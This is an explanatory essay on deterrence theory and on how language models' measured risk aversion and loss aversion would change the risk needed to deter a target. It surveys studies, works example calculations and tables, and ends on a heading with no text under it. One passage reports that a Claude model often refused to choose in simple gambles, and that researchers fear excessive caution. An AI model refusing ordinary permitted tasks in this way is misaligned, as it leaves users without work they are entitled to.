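# Risk preferences and loss aversion of language models, and what they mean for deterrence

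## How a threat depends on its target's attitude to risk

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep someone from acting. For example, a government might try to protect an ally by announcing that it will retaliate against an invasion. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treated deterrence as persuading an opponent that restraint serves the opponent's own interest. Whether a threat works therefore depends on how the target weighs what it keeps by holding back against what it might win or lose by going ahead. Two targets facing the same threat can choose differently if one is more averse to risk than the other.

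Cold War theory assumed that the target was human. RAND, the American research institute, asked in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) what happens once machines make part of the decision. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could act as an adviser. An official would describe a crisis, ask whether to press on, and get a recommendation that reflects some attitude to risk. American officials already have the tools. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reported 1.5 million users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, and ChatGPT joined the platform that August, according to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described software that proposes what to strike. A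 more speculative possibility is that a model could be given the authority to respond to a threat itself. The Autonomous Warfare Command described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is for drones and other unmanned systems, not for language models.

### The deterrence condition

A threat works if the target values restraint above a challenge:

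V(restraint) > V(challenge)

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) described the aim of American nuclear policy as making waiting look better than striking in Soviet calculations at every moment. How much better waiting looked also mattered to Ellsberg, because American estimates of Soviet values could be wrong, and a lost ally or an uprising at home could change those values.

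Some numbers help. Suppose that restraint is worth 0 to the target. A challenge brings a gain of 10 if all goes well and a catastrophe worth −100 if the threat takes effect, which happens with probability p. The expected value of the challenge, the average of its outcomes with each multiplied by its probability, is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. A target that ranks options by this average and nothing else holds back once

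p > 10/110, or about 9.1%.

A target's deterrence threshold is the smallest probability of catastrophe at which it prefers restraint. Schelling gave this result in a general form. If the target gains 1 from an unpunished challenge and loses X from punishment, the threat works when the risk of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). With X = 10, the threshold is one in eleven.

The two calculations use different kinds of numbers. Those in Schelling's and Ellsberg's formulas are utilities, which already reflect how the decision-maker chooses among gambles, so a cautious target has a larger X. The 10 and the −100 above are plain outcomes, like sums of money, so the target's attitude to risk has to be added separately. The 9.1% figure holds only for a target that judges gambles by their average outcome.

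The example also assumes that restraint is perfectly safe, but in Ellsberg's case the United States might strike first if the Soviet planners waited. Ellsberg used "critical risk" for the probability of an American attack at which waiting and striking looked equally good to them. If restraint in the example carries a 5% chance of the same catastrophe, it is worth −5, and the risk of catastrophe needed to deter the challenge rises from 9.1% to 13.6%. A threat of destruction therefore needs a believable promise that the target will be spared if it complies, as Schelling insisted.

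### Near-certain punishment, and the threat that leaves something to chance

If the target believes that a challenge has a 95% chance of bringing catastrophe, its attitude to risk hardly matters. The challenge has an expected value of −94.5, so only an unusually risk-seeking target would go ahead. But the target may not believe the threat, because carrying it out would usually do serious harm to the threatener too. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, argued that this makes such threats inherently implausible. If the target thinks a threat of certain retaliation has only a 5% chance of being carried out, it again faces a gamble with a 5% chance of catastrophe (p = 0.05).

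Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance", a threat to raise the risk of a disaster that neither side fully controls. Announcing that one "may" retaliate is not enough, because the threatener still makes the decision, and the target can guess that it will prefer peace when the moment comes. But a nuclear alert or a limited war can grow into a general war that nobody chose, through a false alarm, panic or a misread signal. A government can therefore credibly threaten to run a small risk of general war, even if nobody would believe a threat to start one deliberately. Schelling defined brinkmanship as creating this kind of shared risk, and compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper with every step, where one side may slip and drag the other down too.

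Such threats involve modest probabilities, at which the target's attitude to risk decides whether it is deterred. Schelling considers a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. At that probability (p = 0.05), the challenge in the example is still worth 4.5 on average, so an expected-value maximiser goes ahead, but a sufficiently cautious target holds back.

Threatening a larger risk than necessary is dangerous because the threat may fail for reasons unrelated to its size, such as a garbled message or a target with quite different aims, and the threatener then faces the risk too. Let the threatener value success at 1, an unpunished challenge at 0 and the shared disaster at −Y, and let P be the probability that the threat fails regardless of its size. Schelling showed that the threat is worth making only if the risk is below (1 − P)/(PY). With Y = 10 and P = 20%, this limit is 40%, far above the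 9.1% needed to deter a target that maximises expected value. With P = 60%, the limit drops to 6.7%, so no risk is both large enough to deter that target and small enough to be worth running, though a more cautious target might still give way at 5%. The smallest risk that will work depends on the target's threshold, and a threatener that misjudges it may make a threat that is useless or needlessly dangerous.

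Risk also matters in compellence, where the threat is meant to make the target act or give something up. Whoever makes a compellent threat often has to start doing harm at once and stop only when the target complies, whereas a deterrent threat can be left in place until the target acts. One example is a person in a boat who rocks it until the other agrees to row. Schelling judged a 1% weekly risk of enormous disaster "somewhat similar" to steady damage of 1% of that disaster each week, but said readers should take the equivalence very flexibly. For an expected-value maximiser, the two are exactly equivalent within any one week. A risk-averse target would prefer the steady damage, so the 1% risk puts more pressure on it. When both sides keep raising the risk, the side that can tolerate more of it has the advantage.

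All of this assumes that the target weighs costs and benefits. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, object that human emotions introduce chance into a crisis in ways that contradict cost-benefit reasoning. A frightened leader may create risk as well as misjudge it. The inequality still correctly describes what a target prefers, but people under pressure may not act on their preferences.

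### Expected utility and risk aversion

Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value. At p = 1/11 (9.1%), the challenge has an expected value of 0, the same as restraint. A risk-averse target already prefers restraint at that probability, so its threshold must be below 9.1%, while a target that likes risk must have a threshold above it.

To get the size of the shift, one needs a theory of how the target values gambles. The classical one is expected utility. It assigns each outcome x a utility u(x), multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome, and adds up the results. In the example this gives

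threshold = (u(10) − u(0)) / (u(10) − u(−100)).

If utility rises linearly with the outcome, the threshold is again 1/11. The threshold falls if each further unit of gain adds less utility and each further unit of loss subtracts more.

A convenient bend is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, with utility u(x) = −exp(−ax). A larger a means more caution. Put into the formula, it yields

threshold = (1 − exp(−10a)) / (exp(100a) − exp(−10a)),

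which approaches 1/11 as a shrinks towards zero and sinks towards nothing as a grows. The word "constant" refers to wealth. Adding the same sum to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by one common factor and leaves their order alone, so a rich target and a poor one with the same a have the same threshold.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a decision-maker finds exactly as good, and it connects the theory to experiments. A 50% chance of $20, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $10. Under CARA, its certainty equivalent is about $9.00 with a = 0.02 per dollar and about $7.60 with a = 0.05. A decision-maker with a = 0.02 would therefore choose the gamble over a sure $8, while one with a = 0.05 would take the $8. Similarly, a threat succeeds when the target's certainty equivalent for the challenge drops below the value of restraint.

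### Prospect theory

CARA describes a target's attitude to risk with a single number and doesn't treat losses differently from gains. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued that people's choices break the rules of expected utility in regular ways. For instance, people give too little weight to outcomes that are merely probable compared with certain ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised the theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, and researchers now fit the revised formulas to language models as well as to people.

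The theory starts from a reference point, the position from which outcomes count as gains or losses. It values them as follows:

- for a gain x, v(x) = x^b
- for a loss of size x, v(−x) = −λ · x^b

The multiplier λ is loss aversion. At λ = 2 a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain, and at λ = 1 there is no loss aversion. An exponent b below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity: each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. (The theory allows separate exponents for gains and losses, but the 1992 estimates came out equal.)

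Probabilities also pass through a curve, the weighting function:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

When c = 1, the function returns the stated probability. For the values below 1 that people's answers suggest, it raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. With the 1992 estimate for losses, a 10% chance is treated as 17% and a 90% chance as 77%.

A target of this kind holds back from the challenge in the example when

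λ · 100^b · w(p) > 10^b · w(1 − p),

where the left side uses the value of c for losses and the right side the value for gains. The table gives the median human estimates and the direction in which each moves the threshold away from 9.1% when the others stay neutral.

| Parameter | Median in Tversky and Kahneman | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, λ | 2.25 | lowers it |
| Diminishing sensitivity, b | 0.88 | raises it |
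| Weighting of the chance of loss, c | 0.69 | lowers it |
| Weighting of the chance of gain, c | 0.61 | lowers it |

Diminishing sensitivity (second row) makes a target harder to frighten with a very large loss, because a loss of 100 feels only about 7.6 times as bad as a loss of 10.

The reference point has no row of its own, but it can change which of the other parameters matter. If a target regards the prize of 10 as already its own, restraint looks like a sure loss of 10, and the challenge looks like a gamble between losing nothing and losing 110. This changes nothing for an expected-value maximiser or a CARA target. For a prospect-theory target, no outcome is a gain any more, so λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and loss aversion no longer affects the choice. Tversky and Kahneman's data show that such a shift can have a large effect. When the bad outcome of an even gamble worsened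 from a loss of $20 to a loss of $50, their subjects wanted the good outcome raised by $62 to compensate. When $70 was added to every fixed amount, so that the bad outcome worsened by the same $30 but remained a gain, they wanted only $29.

Language models are usually compared with these human estimates, which come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who made hypothetical choices over sums of at most a few hundred dollars. The median subject treated a 1% chance of losing $400 like a sure loss of $14, more than three times its expected value, but treated an even chance of losing $200 like a sure loss of $89, less than its expected value of $100. Of the 25 subjects, 22 were cautious about small chances of loss and bold about large ones, with the reverse for gains. This suggests that small risks of disaster may deter people, but the stakes were nowhere near a catastrophe, and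 Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

### Measuring an attitude to risk

The basic way to measure attitude to risk is to offer a choice between a lottery and a sure amount. One choice gives little information, so experimenters vary the sure amount until the subject's preference flips. This lets them estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the subject values as much as the lottery. Tversky and Kahneman showed each lottery beside seven sure amounts, then offered seven more within the narrowed range. They took the certainty equivalent to be the midpoint between the lowest amount the subject accepted and the highest the subject rejected. A multiple price list shows all the choices on one page. For example, it might offer a 50% chance of $20 against sure amounts from $0 to $20 in $1 steps. A subject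 who switches to the sure payment at $9 has a certainty equivalent between $8 and $9.

A single certainty equivalent cannot show why a subject is cautious. Valuing that lottery at $9 is equally consistent with CARA utility with a = 0.02 and with linear utility that treats a 50% chance as 45%. Subjects of these two kinds may respond differently to a small chance of a large loss, which is the case that matters for deterrence. Telling them apart requires several lotteries with different probabilities and prizes.

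A lottery that pays something or nothing doesn't measure loss aversion either. Experimenters measure it with mixed gambles, which can end in a gain or a loss. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how large a possible gain would make them accept an even chance of losing $100, and the median answer was $202. For a possible loss of $25, it was $61. The ratio of gain to loss, about two, directly measures λ, which differs between language models and people.

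Risk questionnaires don't offer gambles, but ask how likely the subject would be to take up skydiving or voice an unpopular opinion at work. To test what a language model's answers mean, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 models two questionnaires and two sets of price lists. They also had the models respond to dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career, and another model judged which responses gave the riskier advice. They dropped models that were too weak or too erratic. For the 29 that remained, questionnaire scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery scores from the price lists did not.

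With prizes of $10, the ordinary price lists could not separate models that behaved quite differently elsewhere, because many models simply picked the option with the higher expected value. Fish and colleagues had to raise the stakes to $1,000 or more before differences appeared. Even then, the questionnaire and the lotteries gave conflicting results. Most models from the AI company Anthropic came out as relatively willing to take risks on the questionnaire but relatively averse to them in the large lotteries.

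Computing a deterrence threshold requires numbers such as a, λ and c, which only lotteries and mixed gambles supply. But a model acting as an adviser writes recommendations about situations described in words, and in the one large comparison, lottery choices failed to predict that kind of output. The dilemmas in that comparison concerned careers and private life, and the lotteries contained no losses, so it leaves open whether mixed gambles would better predict advice in a crisis. A threshold calculated from a model's lottery choices describes how the model handles explicit odds, and applying it to written recommendations requires assuming that the model treats risk the same way in both.

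## Do models maximise expected value or avoid risk?

In the running example, a target that maximises expected value holds back once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 9.1%. A target with CARA utility and a = 0.02 holds back at a lower chance. Its utility is −1 for restraint, −exp(−0.2), or −0.82, for a successful challenge, and −exp(2), or −7.39, for catastrophe. Success raises its utility by 0.18 and catastrophe lowers it by 6.39, about 35 times as much, although the catastrophe is only ten times the size of the prize. With X = 35, Schelling's formula 1/(1 + X) gives a threshold of about 2.8%. A 5% chance of catastrophe would therefore deter this target but not an expected-value maximiser.

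| a | Sure amount as good as a 50% chance of 20 | Weight of the catastrophe relative to the prize | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected value) | 10.0 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 18 | 5.2% |
| 0.02 | 9.0 | 35 | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 7.6 | 375 | 0.3% |

The threshold falls quickly. A target that would accept a certain 9.5 in place of a gamble averaging 10 can already be deterred at 5.2%, so an experiment must measure certainty equivalents precisely to be of much use here. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses the value a = 0.01 per dollar to mark the choices of a suitably cautious AI agent.

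Some evidence suggests that CARA has roughly the right shape for language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models accepted or declined contracts that could earn or lose them money, and the researchers inferred each model's utility function from its decisions. Most models had roughly constant risk aversion until their balance dropped below −2, when they became less risk averse. A target that is already losing may therefore be harder to deter than the table suggests.

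In experiments, some models fall in the top row of this table and others well below it, and the same model can fall in different rows on different tests.

### Small stakes

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same choices to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or a sure 3,500
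- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

Each pair also came in a version with losses instead of gains. The researchers swapped the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation or none, and sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came close to maximising expected value. The choices of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with those of an expected-value maximiser at between 0.86 and 1. For the conversational models GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. Their answers also depended much more on the order of the options and on whether the question was about gains or losses.

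Neither group of models behaved much like people. Of these seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human subjects, at 0.42. The human subjects had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected value, but the gambles resembled classic ones in which people are known not to maximise it.

The choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500 is a demanding test of risk neutrality. Under CARA, only a decision-maker whose risk-aversion coefficient *a* is below about 0.0002 would take the gamble. If the running example uses the same units, a target that takes the gamble has a threshold of at least 9.0%. A reasoning model that always takes it is therefore practically an expected-value maximiser at these stakes.

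The prospect-theory curves that Ge and colleagues fitted to the same data are not reliable enough for calculating thresholds. For questions with stated odds, they estimated b = 0.87 and c = 0.81 for GPT-5.1, which means diminishing sensitivity and overweighting of small chances. The estimates for Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open reasoning model, were b = 1.33 and c = 1.16, which means the reverse. Both curves fit almost perfectly, but three pairs of gambles are too few to tell such curves apart, and the researchers warn against treating the parameters as precise estimates. Their curve for people, with b = 0.87 and c = 0.79, is nearly identical to GPT-5.1's, although people chose far less consistently.

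Newer models seem to come close to maximising expected value even without extended reasoning. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times. A risk-neutral model would have a certainty equivalent of 10 tokens. The figure was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for this comparison, although some prompts asked for an explanation before the answer. Smaller models were less predictable. GPT-4.1 mini had a certainty equivalent of 10.02 and GPT-5.4 nano had one of 7.06, but all sizes of GPT-5.6 were within about half a token of 10.

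Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. The sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so a model scores about this value if it prefers the gamble to 9 tokens and prefers 10 tokens to the gamble. But a decision-maker with a = 0.02 would make the same choices, because its certainty equivalent is just above 9. If one token is one unit of the running example, the result fits any threshold from 2.8% to 9.1%.

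Some models seem to lean towards caution when a gamble and a sure option have the same expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted 99% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option, 3% of those with a lower one, and only 28% of those with an equal one. Some of these gambles involved losses, so the reason could be loss aversion rather than a general dislike of risk.

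Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception to Mikaelson and colleagues' trend. It was more cautious than the other leading models and responded more to what the gamble was about. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly treated choices as numerical problems, even when the scenario included legal or moral constraints. The researchers worry that leading models may be moving towards either excessive caution or rigid neutrality. All the gambles had even odds, so the study doesn't show what these models do when a disaster is unlikely.

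### Larger stakes

Fish and colleagues varied the stakes and gave some of their tests to 547 people as well as models. Besides the questionnaires and lotteries, the models faced two collections of dilemmas, 508 written by participants and 26 taken from real chatbot conversations. For each collection, the models wrote their own advice and rated advice written by other models, bringing the total to eight tests.

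The small lotteries offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10, and each participant had a one-in-ten chance of being paid according to one of their choices. On average, people's certainty equivalents were 41 cents below the expected value and models' were 18 cents below. A model that always chooses the option with the higher expected value, and takes the sure $5 when it ties with a 50% chance of $10, would score 17 cents below, which was also the most common score. At these stakes, the models were on average almost exactly risk-neutral and people were slightly more cautious. People also differed from one another about ten times as much as models did.

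The questionnaire gave the opposite ranking. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks, models averaged 2.67 and people 3.03. Models also preferred the safer of two pieces of advice more strongly than people did. Fish and colleagues conclude that, overall, models are slightly more risk-averse than people, but the results from the small lotteries don't support this.

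The large lotteries offered a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of $1,000, a 1% chance of $10 million, and a 1% chance of $1 billion. Only the models took this test, since paying people at such stakes was impractical. The models' certainty equivalents were on average 32% below the expected value. The shortfall ranged from 5% for xAI's Grok 4.3 to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had answered the small lotteries exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, but its shortfall in the large ones was 39%. Both sets of lotteries used the same wording, so a change of prompt cannot explain the difference.

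Fish and colleagues think that models often treat a small lottery as a maths problem and give the "correct" answer. That is plausible, but a single unchanging attitude to risk could produce the same pattern. For example, a decision-maker with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) of a = 0.0002 per dollar would value a 50% chance of $10 at $5.00, to the nearest cent, and a 50% chance of $1,000 at about $475, which is $25 below its expected value.

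This matters for deterrence because the stakes are high. Suppose one unit in the running example is $100, so that a successful challenge brings $1,000 and the catastrophe costs $10,000. A coefficient of 0.0002 per dollar is then 0.02 per unit, which gives the 2.8% threshold calculated above. A target could therefore appear risk-neutral in a $10 lottery but still give in to a threat that an expected-value maximiser would ignore.

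An average shortfall across the large lotteries also doesn't show that a model was cautious in all of them. In the two lotteries with a 1% chance of winning, the smallest sure amount offered was a tenth of the expected value. A model that always took the sure money in these two, but followed expected value in all three $1,000 lotteries, would have an average shortfall of between 36% and 40%. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 all had a shortfall of 37%, so their apparent caution could come almost entirely from turning down the two lotteries they were unlikely to win.

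The models' explanations show how this happens. Offered a choice between $30,000 and a 1% chance of $10 million, Claude Opus 5 took the $30,000, explaining that the gamble would almost certainly pay nothing and could not be repeated. Grok 4.20 took the gamble because it had the higher expected value. But a model's refusal to gamble on a large gain is poor evidence of how it would respond to a small chance of disaster.

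More capable models gave more consistent answers in all eight tests, and the relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level in seven. Still, nearly half of the models failed the researchers' checks, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both from 2026. To pass, a model had to score at least 95% on questions about economic reasoning and give similar answers when questions were repeated. A single threshold may not mean much for a model that failed these checks.

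### From lotteries to advice

Questionnaires roughly predicted how risky a model's advice would be, but lotteries did not. Among the 29 models, the questionnaire score accounted for 28% of the variation in which advice a model preferred, and the small lotteries for 5%. When models wrote their own advice, an extra point on the questionnaire went with a rise of about five percentage points in the chance of recommending the riskier option. The most and least cautious models were only 1.3 points apart, so their scores predict only a small difference in the advice they write. Five models released after the main study loosely followed the same pattern.

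Models that are more risk-averse in lotteries can even give riskier advice. GPT-4.1 was clearly risk-averse in Mikaelson and colleagues' token game, yet Fish and colleagues found that it gave the riskiest advice of all 29 models on participants' dilemmas. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral in the token game, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave the safest advice. Over these generations, OpenAI's models moved closer to maximising expected value in simple gambles while their advice became more cautious. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than average in the large lotteries, but its advice was the eighth-riskiest.

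Someone who infers a model's attitude to risk in a crisis from its lottery choices could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk needed to deter. Suppose a government is deciding whether to press on with a challenge and asks GPT-5.6 Sol for advice. The state threatening that government might conclude from the model's answers about small gambles that it needs to create a risk above 9%. If the model is as cautious about crises as it is about careers and family decisions, a much smaller risk might be enough. With Claude Opus 5, the threatening state might instead create too little risk.

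Open-ended tasks may be a better measure of what an adviser would do. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), models had to navigate with incomplete information, decide how urgently patients needed treatment, and divide money between investments in a changing market. The researchers concluded that some models have stable attitudes to risk. In these tasks, as in a crisis, a model first has to judge how dangerous the situation is. A cautious choice can therefore come from a high estimate of the danger, a dislike of risk, or both, and someone making a threat would need to know which.

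### Why other experiments find more caution

Models look more risk-averse when they have to answer immediately and there is no simple average to calculate. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation (how much the return varies), and the model had to reply with a single letter.

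All 12 models were willing to give up some return for less variation, but the most cautious, Ministral-3-8B, would give up nearly four times as much as the least cautious, Qwen3-8B. The fitted formula predicts that Qwen3-8B would choose a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% over a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, while Ministral-3-8B would choose the 5% return.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was risk-averse in this experiment but followed expected value in the small lotteries of Fish and colleagues. One possible reason is that the model could reason before answering in the lottery study, while Buchanan and Foster allowed it to answer with only one letter. Another is that the portfolio question sounds like a question about personal finance, where the usual advice is to weigh return against risk. Neither experiment was designed to separate these explanations.

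Some disagreements arise because researchers define "rational" differently. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 older models six questions about preferences, including several from Kahneman and Tversky's work on risky choice. Larger and newer models gave more human-like and less rational answers. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. This looks like the opposite of the trend towards maximising expected value.

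But none of the 12 was a reasoning model, so the results don't contradict the division that Ge and colleagues found. The two studies also define rationality differently. Ge and colleagues count the choice with the highest average payoff as rational, while Bini and colleagues require only that choices fit expected utility theory, which allows risk aversion. In one of their questions, the rational answer is to take a sure $500 over a 50% chance of $1,000, and to make the equivalent choice when the question describes the same outcomes as losses. An expected-value maximiser would be indifferent between the options in both versions.

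A model's attitude to risk can also change when it answers on behalf of someone else. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used surveys in which 1,307 people in four cities chose between lotteries. The researchers gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to answer as that person would. They also instructed the models to pay particular attention to expected values.

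The researchers measured caution with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), whose utility function is u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r). A decision-maker with r = 0 is risk-neutral, and a higher r means more caution. Under CRRA, unlike CARA, a decision-maker's choices stay the same when all amounts, including existing wealth, grow in the same proportion.

| City | People (r) | GPT-4o imitating them (r) | o1-mini imitating them (r) |
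|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

In every city, GPT-4o made people look more cautious than they were. o1-mini did the same except in Hong Kong, where it made them look bolder. The errors could be large. One Sydney lottery offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, which is worth 10.25 on average. Its certainty equivalent is about 7.3 using the real respondents' risk-aversion coefficient r, but 1.7 using GPT-4o's.

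Prompts in Chinese made the imitations less accurate, even though Chinese is closer to the everyday language of the respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing. Switching to Chinese raised GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing from 0.36 to 0.95, while the real figure was 0.13. The spread of imitated answers was also similar in every city, while the spread of real answers varied. Song and colleagues suggest that the models apply one generic attitude to everyone. Both models are now old, and the respondents in Dhaka were all taxi drivers, so the exact figures matter less than the kind of mistake the models made.

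A government might make this mistake if it asked a model how a foreign leader would respond to a threat. Choices under CRRA depend on wealth, so suppose that the target in the running example starts with 200 and would lose half of that in the catastrophe. The threshold is then about 8.0% with the average r of the Sydney respondents and about 5.7% with the r of GPT-4o's imitation. Anyone relying on the imitation would expect a 7% risk of catastrophe to deter the target, but the average respondent would go ahead.

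## Do losses weigh more than gains?

Most of the lotteries described so far could only leave a model better off. The catastrophe in the running example is a loss, and a target that is neutral about gambles over gains may still give losses extra weight. Loss aversion, λ, measures that extra weight. If outcomes otherwise count in proportion to their size and the target takes the odds at face value, its deterrence threshold is

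10 / (10 + 100λ).

This is 9.1% when λ = 1, as before, and 4.3% when λ = 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's figure for people. At the higher λ, a threat needs less than half as much risk to work.

### Measuring λ

The simplest method is to fix the gain and vary the loss. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) offered models a coin toss that either won $6 or lost an amount between $2 and $10. A model that accepts when it risks $4 but refuses when it risks $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, and the researchers took the midpoint, 1.35. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the gain and the loss and fitted the line along which a model accepts half the time. The slope of that line gives λ.

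Choices among losses alone cannot reveal λ. Suppose a model must choose between losing £3 for certain and a 50% chance of losing £8. With linear values, the options are worth −3λ and −4λ, so the sure loss is better whatever λ is. A larger λ widens the gap and should make the model pick the sure loss more reliably, but a more consistent model would do the same. Ge and colleagues never combined a gain and a loss in one gamble, so they left λ out of their main analysis.

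Mixed gambles solve this problem, but the estimates can still mislead. If researchers fit one formula to mixed, gain-only and loss-only gambles together, λ partly reflects how consistently the model chooses among losses. Researchers also cannot measure λ precisely when a model chooses too consistently. In a stock-trading task in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, some models bought every stock whose possible rise exceeded its possible fall and never bought one when the two were equal. Any λ slightly above 1 fits that behaviour. The fitted value was 1.106, which could mean mild loss aversion or just a rule for breaking ties, and the researchers decline to interpret it.

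### The disputed human figure

Tversky and Kahneman estimated people's λ at 2.25, but later estimates vary widely. Yechiam and Tarabeih summarise three. Brown and colleagues pooled 150 studies in 2024 and got 1.96. In the same year, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got 1.31 from 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown's data in 2025 and found 1.07 in experiments where gains and losses were equally large and came in no particular order.

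The range of amounts could matter because people may judge each amount against the others they see. If an experiment offers gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, a $20 loss is the largest loss but a $20 gain is only mid-range, and this alone may make subjects look loss averse. Yechiam co-wrote both the summary and the paper with the lowest estimate, so this account of the dispute is not neutral. Still, describing a model's loss aversion as "human-like" is not very informative when the human estimates imply thresholds anywhere from 4.3% to 8.5%.

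### Estimates for language models

*The psychophysics of affect* has the broadest set of estimates. Nine models each completed the main task 30 times, making 90 choices per run. In a third of the choices, the model could either stay at £0 or take a gamble with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. The amounts ran from £0.20 to £12, and the possible gain was usually between half and three times the possible loss. The remaining choices involved only gains or only losses. Each choice came in a separate prompt, and the instructions asked the model to select the option it would prefer.

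The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick, but these two models made the least orderly choices. GPT-4o mini took 54% of the gambles that were worse on average than the sure option. Llama 4 Maverick took only 32% of the better ones, and none of the researchers' formulas described its choices well. The other seven models had a λ between 1.03 and 1.19. Five of them followed expected value closely, taking at least 94% of the better gambles and at most 10% of the worse ones. These models are much less loss averse than Tversky and Kahneman's students, but not clearly different from people as Yechiam and Zeif describe them.

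Tak and colleagues also found little loss aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it could reason before answering, although steering it towards fear made it more cautious. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a higher λ of 1.54 for a Qwen model, but it also estimates exponents of 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses, so large losses count for somewhat less than their size and large gains for somewhat more. With these estimates and the odds taken at face value, the threshold in the running example is 9.3%, almost the same as for an expected-value maximiser, so a λ well above 1 doesn't guarantee that a target is easy to deter.

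Older models differ more. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with 747 people. Each model played 30 sessions of 90 choices. It started with 500 points, was told to maximise its total, and saw the result of each choice before making the next. The average λ fell from 2.72 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were in between, with values similar to people's.

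There are reasons to doubt that GPT-4.1 gives a loss little more than half the weight of an equal gain, as a λ of 0.57 implies. The fit did not allow values below 0.5, so an average of 0.57 means that at least half of the sessions produced a λ below 0.65, close to that limit. Wang and colleagues also fitted all three kinds of gamble together, so erratic choices among losses could have lowered the estimate. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often overall as an expected-value maximiser would, and it was clearly cautious in Mikaelson and colleagues' token game. The downward trend is more believable than its last value. Wang and colleagues' suggested explanation, which they did not test, is that training rewards answers that people find helpful, and that in numerical problems these tend to be the answers with the highest expected value.

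The table converts the main estimates into thresholds, with linear values and undistorted odds.

| Whose choices | λ | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People, Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 4.3% |
| People, Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 4.9% |
| People, Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | 7.1% |
| People, Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.72 | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 5.9% |
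| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 14.9% |

### A preference or a recited finding?

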